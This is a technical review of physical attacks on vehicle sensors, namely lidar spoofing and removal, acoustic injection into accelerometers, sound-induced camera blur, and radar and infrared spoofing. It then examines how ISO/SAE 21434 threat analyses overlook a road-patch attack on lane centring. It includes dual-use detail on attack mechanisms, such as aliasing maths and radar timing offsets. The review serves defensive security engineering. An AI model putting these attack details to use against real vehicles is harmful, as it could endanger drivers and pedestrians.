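The Livox Horizon has timing randomization but no fingerprinting, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. The AT128 results show no effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The researchers attribute the attack's decline at close range to their device, which sometimes failed to register the lidar's beam and so did not fire.

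At the same speed, a synchronized attack on a VLP-32c, which has neither protection, created a false wall. The wall contained about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away.

The team tested a self-driving vehicle only at lower speeds, not at 60 km/h. They put a VLP-32c lidar on a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under the removal attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In a separate run at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers expect similar results at higher speeds. They had no access to the lidars that companies such as Waymo build for their own robotaxis.

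### Stronger protection for lidar

These experiments support timing randomization as a defence against injected objects and fingerprinting as a partial defence against removal, provided the fingerprint is strict enough. Even the non-adaptive attack defeated the fingerprinting in the Livox Mid-360.

A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules cap the laser's total power. If *N* pulses share that power, the lidar's range falls by a factor of roughly the square root of *N*, so four pulses would roughly halve it. Timing randomization doesn't reduce range in this way, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend making it as large as possible.

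Adding a camera may help, but an attacker can plan for one. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which keeps the false lidar points consistent with the camera image. For instance, if the points lie along the same line of sight as a real car, the image shows a car in that direction, and the fused result can place the car at the wrong distance.

Removal attacks leave a distinctive patch of random points, which software could detect. The vehicle could then slow down, but it still could not detect what was behind the noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the scrambled points contain almost no information about the scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform, the record of received light over time that the lidar later reduces to points.

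Other work from 2026 widens the range of attacks that a defence must handle. *ATLAS* (2026) provides more than 460,000 scans for testing detectors against injection and removal attacks. The scans come from real drives, but the attacks are simulated, so a detector that scores well would still need testing against a physical laser. *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses software to delete the false points that a mirror creates by deflecting a lidar's beam. The echo in a mirror attack is the lidar's own pulse, so a fingerprint check would presumably accept it.

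*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacks localization, the process by which a vehicle works out where it is by matching lidar scans to its surroundings. The attack adds false points that change from scan to scan, which makes the software match the scans wrongly even in cities with plenty of real features. Zhang and colleagues explain how such an error can make a vehicle drift if lidar dominates the sensor fusion. Nagata and colleagues' defence compares the lidar position with the movement measured by inertial sensors. It detected the attack and limited the drift in their tests, but it depends on inertial readings that an attacker may be able to falsify with sound.

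### Turning a tone into false movement

A tone near an accelerometer's resonant frequency shakes the tiny mass on springs inside it, so the voltage that represents acceleration oscillates. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) stresses that the injected signal always oscillates in this way. The vibration reverses thousands of times a second, much faster than the vehicle movements that the system tracks.

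Sampling can make it look slow. The sensor's converter reads the voltage at fixed intervals, and whatever happens between readings is lost. Suppose the tone is 3,001 Hz and the converter takes 1,000 samples per second. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual-reality and similar headsets, models the false acceleration as a cosine added to the real one. At sample number *n*, leaving out the wave's size and starting point, the cosine is

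cos(2π × 3,001 × *n*/1,000) = cos(2π × 3*n* + 2π × *n*/1,000) = cos(2π × *n*/1,000)

The tone completes 3.001 cycles between samples. Whole cycles don't change the sampled values, so the samples are identical to those of a 1 Hz wave, and the sensor reports a slow rocking movement once per second. Engineers call this aliasing. At exactly 3,000 Hz, every sample falls at the same point in the wave, so the sensor reports a constant acceleration.

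A filter in front of the analog-to-digital converter should remove everything above half the sampling rate. Trippel and colleagues showed in *WALNUT* (2017) that the filters in real accelerometers did not always do so. According to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, the attacks exploited poorly designed filters and amplifiers. A strong tone can overdrive an amplifier so that it clips the wave. If it clips one side more than the other, the wave's average is no longer zero, and this shift changes slowly enough to pass through a filter. By varying the tone, Trippel and colleagues controlled the output well enough to trace the word "WALNUT" in the readings.

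Such control is easily disrupted. If the converter in the example ran at 1,000.1 samples per second, the false movement would slow from 1 Hz to 0.7 Hz. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that some sensors respond to sound along only one axis, and others along all three but at different frequencies. In 2019 they considered it an open question whether anyone could control all three axes precisely or for long. Attacks can also work against combined sensors. Nashimoto and colleagues used sound and electromagnetic interference together to control the orientation calculated from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer.

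Most of these experiments targeted individual sensors or consumer devices, but in *ESP Spoofing* (2022), Hong and colleagues studied gyroscopes in vehicles. Tests on an exposed sensor don't show whether sound from outside a moving car would still be strong enough to affect the sensor after passing through the car's body.

### Blurring a camera with sound

Some cameras use motion sensors to stabilize the picture. When the sensor reports a shake, the camera moves its optics or adjusts the image to compensate. If a tone makes the sensor report a shake that did not occur, the correction blurs the image.

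Ji, Cheng and colleagues used this effect against object detectors in *Poltergeist* (2021). According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), the attacker first finds the frequency that distorts the picture most and measures the blur it causes, then searches for the sound that produces the most misleading blur. The survey also describes TPatch, a printed patch that misleads a detector only when a sound blurs the camera's view of it, so inspecting the patch alone might reveal nothing wrong.

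*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) extends the idea to software that follows objects across several frames. It models the camera's vibration as a smooth oscillation during each exposure and searches for the most damaging one. The resulting blur is simulated, so the paper shows that trackers are sensitive to it but not whether a loudspeaker near a road could produce it.

### Ultrasonic, radar and infrared attacks

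An attacker can time false signals more easily against ultrasonic parking sensors than against lidar, because sound is almost a million times slower than light. An echo that arrives a millisecond early makes an obstacle appear only about 17 centimetres closer, so the attacker does not need nanosecond electronics. *Light Commands* (2020) credits Yan and colleagues with overloading these sensors and feeding them false echoes. Because the sensors have a short range, the danger is mainly during parking and other slow manoeuvres.

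To make a radar detect a false object, an attacker has to imitate the radar's chirp. If the copy starts 66.7 nanoseconds later than a real echo would, the beat frequency rises and the radar reports an object 10 metres further away. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes an attack that did this with a cheap copy of the target's radar chip, synchronized with the target, and gives a margin of ±10 metres for the spoofed distance. An attacker can also jam a radar by overloading its receiver. Jamming does not require this timing, but it does not let the attacker create a chosen false object.

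Cameras can register infrared light, which people cannot see, but manufacturers usually fit a filter that blocks it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had to remove one to build their lidar tracker. On a camera without an effective filter, an infrared laser could add marks to the image that a driver would not notice. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared reflections in this way against traffic sign recognition. *GhostImage* (2020) projected visible light into the lens to create false patterns, using a beam too narrow for bystanders to see. Its tests included a home security camera, and an attacker using it against a car would have to keep the beam on a moving lens.

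### The sensor as an interface

All these signals reach the sensor through the physical channel it uses to measure the world. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains that a false lidar pulse arrives the same way as a genuine one, so the sensor treats it as legitimate. The attacker does not send a message over the vehicle's network or break a communication protocol.

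A security analyst could still draw this attack on an ordinary system diagram, as an arrow from the attacker to the lidar's aperture, the window through which the lidar receives light. The lidar is a vehicle component, its point cloud is data whose integrity matters, and timing randomization is a control that an engineer can specify for the lidar. Gupta and Passerone similarly list inputs as an attack surface of a vision system, alongside its data and models.

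The road patch attack is harder to show in a diagram because the attacker acts on the road, which is not part of the vehicle, and the camera receives ordinary reflected daylight.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Where it enters the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar spoofing | Laser pulses | The lidar's optical window |
| Radar spoofing | An imitation chirp | The radar's antenna |
| Sound at an accelerometer | A tone near resonance | The sensor's casing |
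| Electromagnetic interference | Radio-frequency energy | The sensor's circuits |
| Road patch | Nothing | Reflected daylight enters the camera lens |

An analyst who lists only a sensor's aperture as its interface would miss attacks that use sound or electromagnetic interference. Sound can shake an accelerometer through its casing. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to disturb five lidars without sending light through their optics. The attack hid an object from five metres away without precise aiming, and could switch some lidars off.

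Some attacks also fall between sending a signal and altering the scene. A laser aimed at a traffic sign delivers the attacker's light to a camera, much as a laser fired at a lidar delivers it to the lidar, but the light reflects off the sign first. A roadside mirror emits nothing but redirects the lidar's own pulses. If the interface is any place where outside energy enters a sensor, it includes the camera lens, and daylight from a road patch passes through the lens just as a laser beam would. An analyst who includes laser attacks but excludes the patch therefore needs another criterion, such as requiring the attacker to act directly on a vehicle component.

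## How a threat analysis traces an attack through a vehicle

Cybersecurity engineers use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 to find and rank attacks on a vehicle. In published examples, the attacker usually takes over one control unit through a wireless or diagnostic connection and uses it to send false messages. Someone who lays a road patch sends no messages, so engineers can leave the patch out of the analysis when they draw the system boundary, list what needs protection, or search for attack routes. The standard's definitions are broad enough to include the patch, so the omission seems to come mainly from how people apply them.

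### The standard's headlamp example

An annex of the standard illustrates the method with an automatic headlamp system, an example that other publications have widely reused. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) bases its description of the system on a draft of the standard. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tables of the published version. The example also appears in *道路車輛網路安全工程產業指引* (2026), a cybersecurity guideline from Taiwan's association of vehicle manufacturers (TTVMA).

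A TARA starts from an item definition, which describes the item's functions, boundary and preliminary architecture, and states assumptions about its surroundings. The headlamp system turns the lamps on and off at the driver's request and switches from high beam to low beam when a camera detects an oncoming car. A body control unit sends lamp requests to a power switch over a CAN bus, a shared line that carries messages between control units. A gateway controls which messages reach this bus from the rest of the vehicle, including those from a diagnostic socket and a navigation unit with cellular and Bluetooth connections. The socket and the two wireless connections are outside the item's boundary.

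The analysts then identify assets, which ISO/SAE 21434 defines as objects that have value or contribute to value. Each asset has at least one cybersecurity property, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. Compromising that property can lead to a damage scenario, an adverse consequence for a road user. TTVMA identifies four assets in the headlamp system: the lamp request, the signal that reports an oncoming car, the body control unit's firmware and the camera unit's firmware. If the lamp request loses its integrity, the lights may go out at night and the car may hit a tree. If the oncoming-car signal loses its integrity, the high beam may dazzle another driver. If that signal becomes unavailable, the lamps stay on low beam and the driver sees less of the road.

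An asset and its damage scenario define each other. In *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, Bühl, who manages a TARA tool at the software company itemis, counts an element as an asset only if the analyst can name a property whose violation would cause harm, and say who would be harmed and how. He points out that the annex marks only integrity for the lamp request because its damage scenarios concern lamps that go out unintentionally.

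Analysts rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. In the published example, the collision with the tree is rated severe. Dantas and colleagues, working from the draft, rated the sudden loss of headlights one level lower, as major. Bühl considers impact rating the most subjective step of the method.

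A threat scenario names the asset, the compromised property and the cause. In the example, an attacker forges the lamp request, so the request loses its integrity and the lamps go out. Analysts can look for such scenarios with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist covering spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

The attack path gives the steps. Marques and colleagues reproduce one that begins with Bluetooth:

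1. The attacker compromises the navigation unit through its Bluetooth interface.
2. The navigation unit transmits malicious control signals.
3. The gateway forwards the signals to the power switch.
4. The signals imitate a request to turn the lamps off.

Each path then receives an attack feasibility rating. The standard offers three methods for this, and the simplest is based on how remote the attacker can be. TTVMA rates the feasibility of the forged lamp request as high over the cellular network, moderate over Bluetooth and low through the diagnostic socket, which requires access to the car. Another method multiplies four values from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security engineers use to rate software flaws.

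The most detailed method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment that the attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For example, TTVMA scores an attack that floods the bus with messages through a Bluetooth adapter in the diagnostic socket:

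1 (up to a week) + 8 (experts in several fields) + 7 (confidential information) + 4 (limited physical access) + 4 (specialized equipment) = 24

A matrix combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. Marques and colleagues reproduce the one from the standard's example.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
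| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged lamp request sent over Bluetooth has a severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4. Flooding the bus to keep the lamps on low beam has a moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk value is 2.

Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat each risk. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) lists the options as avoiding, reducing, sharing or retaining the risk. If the manufacturer decides to reduce the risk, it sets a cybersecurity goal, such as protecting the integrity of the lamp request. If it decides to share or retain the risk, it makes a cybersecurity claim, a statement about the risk that can include the justification for the decision.

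### Where the road patch drops out

ISO/SAE 21434 describes an item as all the electronic equipment and software in a vehicle that help to provide a particular function. For a lane-centring system, the item includes the front camera, the computer that finds the lane and calculates a path, and the electronics that turn the steering, but not the road. The standard also excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as a manufacturer's servers, from its scope, although analysts may consider them.

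A threat analysis can include attacks that start outside the item's boundary. In the headlamp example, the attacks start at the system's Bluetooth, cellular and diagnostic connections, which are all outside it. But an architecture diagram shows those connections as lines leading towards the item, and it may have no line from the road to the camera.

The item definition may include the road only as an assumption, such as that lane markings are visible and correct. A road patch makes that assumption false, so an analysis that relies on it will not consider the patch. According to Bühl, a manufacturer that accepts a risk based on such an assumption has to document a cybersecurity claim. The claim should leave a record of the decision, provided someone noticed the risk in the assumption.

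The asset list can also leave the patch out. TTVMA describes taking assets from a predefined library as the most common practice. Its own categories are identity and configuration data, firmware and applications (including their cryptographic keys), data that the vehicle collects or generates, and communications. Ansys' tool documentation, *Context Definition*, instead advises users to treat every element of the architecture as a candidate asset. Bühl complains that many asset lists are just copies of the component list, with confidentiality, integrity and availability ticked in every row. Both approaches favour things that already appear in the vehicle's electronic design.

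The camera could still be listed as an asset, since Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, name sensors among the possible assets. An analyst who followed the headlamp example would probably also list the lane data that the detector passes to the control program, just as the example lists the oncoming-car signal. If that data lost its integrity, the car could steer into oncoming traffic, so the TARA would already include the harm that a road patch can cause.

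The analysis might still omit the patch as a cause of false lane data. If the analyst attributed false lane data only to forged messages and altered firmware, engineers would authenticate the messages and check the firmware's signature. Neither measure would stop the patch from working, because the car's genuine software calculates the false lane and sends it in a genuine message. The finished analysis would nevertheless list the integrity of the lane data as protected.

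The search for attack paths determines whether the analysis finds the missing cause. Every headlamp attack path given by TTVMA and by Marques and colleagues begins with a cellular, Bluetooth or diagnostic connection, although the system contains a camera. Someone at the roadside could presumably point a pair of lamps at that camera, make it report an oncoming car and keep the headlamps on low beam. The example reaches the same damage scenario by flooding the bus with messages, but the roadside attacker would not need the navigation unit, the gateway or the bus.

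TTVMA's tables are illustrative and end in ellipses, but its advice on finding further attack paths still points towards electronic intrusion. It recommends that each attack step correspond, as far as possible, to an identifiable vulnerability, such as an unencrypted link or an open debugging port, and it directs analysts to public databases of software vulnerabilities. An analyst might not think to look there for a lane detector's response to a printed pattern.

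Other accounts also treat an attack as a path through the vehicle's electronics. The testing company UL explains that, to compromise the CAN bus, an attacker has to find a way through the system. Abouelnaga and Jakobs analyze an attack that gives cars false speed limits. They take their assets (wired infrastructure, roadside units, wireless data and authorization keys) from EVITA, a project on securing vehicle networks. The attacks they rate use the roadside units and wireless messages, and EVITA's scope excludes physical modification of the units. Researchers had demonstrated years earlier that an altered sign could also give a false limit to a car that reads signs with a camera.

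### How automated tools search for paths

Software that finds attack paths needs an explicit rule about where they can begin. Ebrahimi and colleagues define an attack path as "a sequence of steps from a valid attack surface leading to an asset". This is narrower than the standard's definition, which does not mention an attack surface. Their method uses the ThreatGet tool. The analyst draws a diagram of the vehicle's components and the data flowing between them, and the method then builds a tree with an asset at the root and the vehicle's external interfaces at the leaves. Each route from a leaf to the root is a chain of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

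In their running example, an attacker joins an unprotected Wi-Fi network in the vehicle and sends braking commands to a control unit that does not check who sent them. The vehicle brakes hard and another one hits it from behind. The CVSS method gives this path a score of

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The factor 0.62 reflects an attacker within wireless range, and 0.77 reflects a simple attack. The attacker needs no special privileges and no action by the user, and each of these conditions contributes a factor of 0.85. The score corresponds to medium feasibility.

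In the same example, Ebrahimi and colleagues also treat a lidar and a satellite-navigation receiver as entry points, so a path does not have to begin with a network connection. One rule flags a lidar that has no backup, and another flags a control unit that does not validate its sensor input. Together, the two rules produce a path from the lidar to the control unit that requires no network intrusion.

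An analyst could write similar rules for a camera, but a check for redundancy would not be enough for the road patch, because a second camera would satisfy the check and still capture the same patch. The rule would have to check whether the vehicle has an independent way of finding the lane.

In their case study of SPIDER, a mobile robot for testing perception and decision-making systems, Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a painted traffic sign, an attack similar to the road patch, as an example of vandalism. They also describe the environment as a medium through which attackers can exploit vulnerabilities. However, they restrict the threat model to remote attacks, which reach the vehicle over a network or from within wireless range, so the painted sign falls outside it.

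*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DefenseWeaver, software that combines a path search with large language models. A user describes the vehicle's components and the channels between them, and specifies a target and a set of entry points. The software represents the vehicle as a directed graph, with components as nodes and channels as arrows. A depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying the next, lists every route without loops from an entry point to the target. The software discards components on none of these routes. Language models then propose ways to attack each remaining component and rate how feasible each attack is.

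In one example, the target is the processor of the body control module, and the entry points are the infotainment system and the diagnostic port. The search finds the route from the infotainment system through the gateway to the target. Applied to lane centring, a search with the same entry points could not return this route:

camera → lane detector → steering controller

The search misses the road patch attack because its route through the vehicle begins at the camera, which the user has not listed as an entry point. If the user added the camera, the search would find the route without any change to the algorithm.

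Even with the camera included, DefenseWeaver might not propose a road patch. Its language models work from each component's listed hardware and software, and their expert training material covers 116 automotive threat scenarios. They might suggest tampering with the camera's firmware instead. Users can also tell DefenseWeaver to exclude physical attacks. Yang and colleagues give invasive techniques such as opening up a chip as examples of these attacks, but a broadly worded exclusion could also rule out the road patch.

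These choices matter more as companies automate the analysis. Commercial platforms used by the carmaker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have generated more than 8,200 attack trees with DefenseWeaver. In four automotive projects, the tool identified 11 attack paths that penetration testers confirmed and manufacturers or suppliers then fixed. This is good evidence that it finds real attacks, but such tests cannot measure how many it misses when nobody has listed the entry point.

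### What the standard's wording allows

Most of the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 fit the road patch. An attack path is a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", and printing a patch and laying it on a road are deliberate actions. The attacker can be any person or group that carries them out. A weakness is a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and the standard's first example is a missing requirement. A lane detector that follows a printed pattern has such a characteristic, and its specification may well lack a requirement to resist such patterns. None of these definitions mentions unauthorized access or a communication interface.

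The attack is hard to classify as a threat scenario, which by definition requires a potential compromise of an asset's cybersecurity property. The camera image is a poor candidate for the compromised asset because the camera correctly records the marks on the road. The lane data is a better candidate, but whether it loses its integrity depends on what integrity means, and the term is not among the 40 that the standard defines.

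Dantas and colleagues describe the integrity of a message as its accuracy and completeness. By this definition, the patch compromises the integrity of the lane data, because the data gives the wrong shape for the lane. Abouelnaga and Jakobs instead call data intact if nobody has modified it without authorization or by accident. By their definition, the lane data keeps its integrity, because the car's own software produced it and nobody changed it afterwards.

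An analyst can avoid this dispute by treating lane centring itself as the asset. In the standard's own example of a threat scenario, forging messages to the braking control unit compromises the integrity of the messages and, as a result, of the braking function. If a braking function can lose integrity, so can a lane-centring function that someone has caused to steer the vehicle out of its lane. Bühl also recommends modelling functions as assets, because the damage arises at the level of the function.

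ISO/SAE 21434 also leaves the list of properties open. It defines a cybersecurity property as an attribute that can be worth protecting, and such attributes "include" confidentiality, integrity and availability. An analyst could add the correctness of the perceived lane and state what would count as compromising it.

The standard's general description of the analysis does not establish a separate requirement for a breach, although it refers to malicious actions and to damage from compromising the cybersecurity of the vehicle's electronic systems. A stricter reader could object that a lane detector that processes a genuine image exactly as designed has arguably not been compromised. But the standard defines cybersecurity as the sufficient protection of assets against threat scenarios, so the objection depends on which assets and properties the analyst has chosen.

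The method also gives analysts ways to find the patch. Bühl notes that they may work through the steps in any order, so they could start with a car leaving its lane and look for every way an attacker might cause it. The standard suggests considering foreseeable misuse and abuse, which TTVMA interprets as actions an attacker can carry out. Sato and colleagues described the road patch in 2020, a year before the standard appeared, so a manufacturer would struggle to call it unforeseeable today.

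On balance, the standard's wording allows analysts to include the road patch but does not direct them to look for it. The omission comes mainly from the asset libraries and lists of entry points used in practice, which favour electronic intrusion. The standard's headlamp example also contributes, because other authors have copied it closely. The evidence about practice is indirect, since it comes from guidelines, tools and research papers, and manufacturers' internal TARAs may cover more than these sources suggest.

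If cybersecurity analysts leave the road patch out, the safety team may never hear about it from them. ISO/SAE 21434 requires organizations to maintain communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines such as functional safety, and gives threat scenarios and hazard information as examples of what they might exchange. That exchange can alert the safety team to the patch only if someone has recorded it as a threat.

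### Plans for a second edition

The committee responsible for the standard plans to keep the present scope and structure in the second edition. Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the joint ISO and SAE working group, presented the plans in *Roadmap and development status* on 9 December 2025. The group had collected comments on the first edition in 2024 and decided on the main issues in November 2025. The new edition will again leave out external systems, but will refer to the standards that apply to them and clarify how they relate to the vehicle.

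Excluding external systems does not settle whether the analysis can leave out the road patch. The standard's example of an external system is a back-end server, and a printed sheet is hardly a system in that sense. Even if the road counted as an external system, the camera and the lane detector would still be part of the item, and engineers would have to protect them against attacks from outside.

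The planned guidance could make more difference. Krzeszewski says the group intends to explain how to do a TARA in various situations, including from a supplier's point of view, and to provide at least two examples so that neither is taken as a blueprint. He does not mention in his presentation an example in which the attacker deceives a camera, but one would show analysts how to treat such a case without any change to the scope.

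The group expected to start work in 2026 and to need at least three years, so the new edition is unlikely to appear before 2029. TTVMA's September 2026 guideline still follows the 2021 edition.

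## Adding the road scene to the threat analysis and rating the risk

Carmakers can include the road in a threat analysis under the current edition of the standard. Researchers have proposed listing visible features of the road as assets, listing the output of the perception software as an asset, or working backwards from dangerous steering and braking commands. Any of these approaches can add the road patch to the analysis. Rating its risk is harder, because the standard's example methods can give the same patch a risk value of 2 or 5 out of 5, depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker.

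### Making the road an asset

*Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) argues that earlier models of vehicle attackers concentrated too much on networks or on sensors. It gives altered road signs as an example of an attack that such models miss. It proposes instead the perception lifecycle, which follows information from an object on the road to the data that the car stores about it.

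| Stage | What it covers | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotype | The observable traits of a road object, such as its size, colour and behaviour | Counterfeit road markings |
| Acquisition | The signal's journey to the sensor, and the detection and classification of the object | Replayed lidar pulses |
| Processing | The matching and tracking of objects across data sources | Radio messages from vehicles that do not exist |
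| Storage | Tracks, maps and algorithms | A malicious software update |

Monteuuis and colleagues borrow "phenotype" from biology, where it means an organism's observable traits, and apply it to road objects such as signs and markings. They call an attacker who changes a road object's observable traits a Ground Truth Falsifier. This attacker affects the camera indirectly, through the altered object. The corresponding security goal, phenotype integrity, is to protect those traits from malicious alteration.

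Phenotype integrity is closer to existing methods than its name suggests. Monteuuis and colleagues compared their goals with STRIDE and with confidentiality, integrity and availability, and found that both already covered the integrity and availability of road objects. An analyst could therefore keep the familiar properties and add only the missing asset.

It is hard to decide which objects to list. An analyst who listed lane markings would catch the Tencent stickers, which imitate a marking, but could still miss the road patch, which alters the asphalt between the lines. The list would have to include the whole road surface, and also billboards, parked vehicles and pedestrians' clothing, since a camera sees all of them.

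A carmaker also has little power to protect a road. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest anti-graffiti coatings for signs, but road authorities would have to apply them, and a coating on the asphalt would not stop someone from laying a printed sheet on top. Their other proposals suit a vehicle better, since the car itself could check whether its data sources agree, for instance by comparing the detected lane with a stored map, and record any conflict for later investigation. They acknowledge that such recordings raise privacy problems. It is therefore more useful for a carmaker to treat the road as the start of an attack path than as an asset to protect.

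### Making perception an asset

The carmaker does control the software that interprets the road. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the safety team's HARA and the security team's TARA in one workflow for this software. Both analyses use the same item definition, a neural network that receives camera images and passes its results to the planner of a car that drives itself at Level 3 or above.

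The analyst works through five known weaknesses of neural networks instead of searching the vehicle's architecture for entry points. The networks handle unfamiliar scenes badly, need a lot of computing power, make decisions that are hard to explain, sometimes detect physically implausible objects, and can produce a different output after a small change in the input. For each weakness, the analyst looks for a hazard and a threat scenario in which someone exploits that weakness. On the security side, these weaknesses affect three assets: sensor data, the network's behaviour and the perception outputs.

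In one threat scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact as high, because the car may crash, and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically close. They rate the risk as high and recommend reducing it, partly by training the network on adversarial examples. They give the same feasibility and risk ratings to a crafted object placed in the scene. The road patch would fit beside these two scenarios, with the false lane as the compromised perception output.

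Pavlitska and colleagues say they assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. Some of the results are debatable. For example, poisoning the network's training data has a higher feasibility rating than putting a sticker on a vehicle, although the poisoner has to get manipulated images into the training set. The workflow covers only cameras, so it would need extending to cover attacks on other sensors, such as a laser aimed at a lidar or a tone played at a gyroscope.

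Ghosh and colleagues applied a TARA to vehicle perception in 2023 and included altered traffic signs among the scenarios. Grosse and Alahi rated the exposure and severity of attacks on automated driving in 2024 but did not carry out a complete TARA.

A security engineer might object to this use of "integrity". In another of Pavlitska and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker puts a kind of object that was missing from the network's training data in front of the car. This counts as a violation of the integrity of the network's behaviour, even though nobody has altered the network or its data. "Integrity" here means that the network's output correctly describes the scene.

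With that change, any mistake that someone could provoke on purpose becomes a cybersecurity problem, including a failure to recognize a mattress that a prankster leaves in the lane. The TARA then starts to duplicate the SOTIF analysis. Correct judgement is also harder to verify than message integrity, because no authentication code can establish what is on the road and no perception network is right every time.

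An analyst can reduce the problem by protecting a narrower property. For example, a requirement might state that no printed pattern of a given size, placed within the lane, may shift the detected lane by more than a set distance. Engineers can test this requirement, and the system can meet it without perfect vision. Some overlap with SOTIF remains, so two teams may find the same patch, but that is better than both missing it.

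### Starting from a dangerous command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids the argument about assets. It is a safety method for finding accidents that could arise from the way a system controls something, even when no component has failed. Young and Leveson extended it to security in 2013 as STPA-Sec, which *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes as a way to derive safety and security results together.

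*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses STPA to find sensor attacks on a car with automatic emergency braking. The researchers drew the control loop, defined the hazards and looked for control actions that could cause them. STPA sorts these unsafe control actions into four types, which for lane centring might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Invented example for lane centring |
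|---|---|
| The system gives a command that causes a hazard | It steers left on a straight road |
| The system does not give a necessary command | It does not steer in a bend |
| The command comes too early or too late | It starts turning after the bend has begun |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps turning after the bend has ended |

The analyst then looks for causes of each one. A car might steer left on a straight road because its control program received the wrong lane shape. A damaged camera, a forged network message, a botched road repair or a printed patch could cause that error. The analyst identifies the patch as a possible cause without listing the road as an asset or deciding whether the lane data has lost its integrity.

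This approach is the least likely to leave the camera out, but it doesn't identify the attack automatically. In the emergency-braking study, the researchers matched the causes of hazards with a list of published attacks on radars, cameras and lidars. If the list had omitted printed patterns, the analysis would still have recorded "wrong external information" as a possible cause, but someone would have had to think of a way to cause it.

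STPA also does not rank its findings. *UniSTPA* (2025) mentions work in which Liu and colleagues added STRIDE and a Bayesian network, a statistical model, to a variant of STPA to calculate risks for connected automated vehicles. A carmaker that follows ISO/SAE 21434 needs a risk value, so it would have to transfer the findings into a TARA. This is fairly simple for the road patch. Leaving the lane becomes the damage scenario, the false lane the threat scenario, and laying the patch the attack path. Bosch engineers have proposed a similar transfer from HARA results to a TARA.

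### Scoring the patch by the attacker's effort

Once the patch is in the TARA as an attack path, it needs a feasibility rating. The standard's points method rates attack potential, which is the effort an attack requires. The table uses example point values that *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces from the standard. The scores for the patch are illustrative assumptions for two attackers, the person who first designs a road patch for OpenPilot and a follower who already has working software for the published method.

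| Factor | Example points | First designer | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 4 |
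| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 31 | 12 |
| Feasibility | | Very low | High |
| Risk value for a severe impact | | 2 | 5 |

Both attackers score zero for knowledge because OpenPilot's code is public. The window of opportunity is moderate because the attackers have to lay a long sheet in a traffic lane and keep it there until a suitable car arrives. They need a large-format printer and a powerful computer, which count as specialized equipment in the table. Counting these as standard would lower the totals to 27 and 8 but leave both feasibility ratings unchanged.

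The impact is severe in both cases because the car may hit an oncoming truck. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) also rates a sustained departure from the lane at road speed as severe. The same patch therefore receives either the lowest or the highest risk value in the severe row of the example matrix, depending on the attacker. Elapsed time accounts for 16 of the 19 points separating the two attackers.

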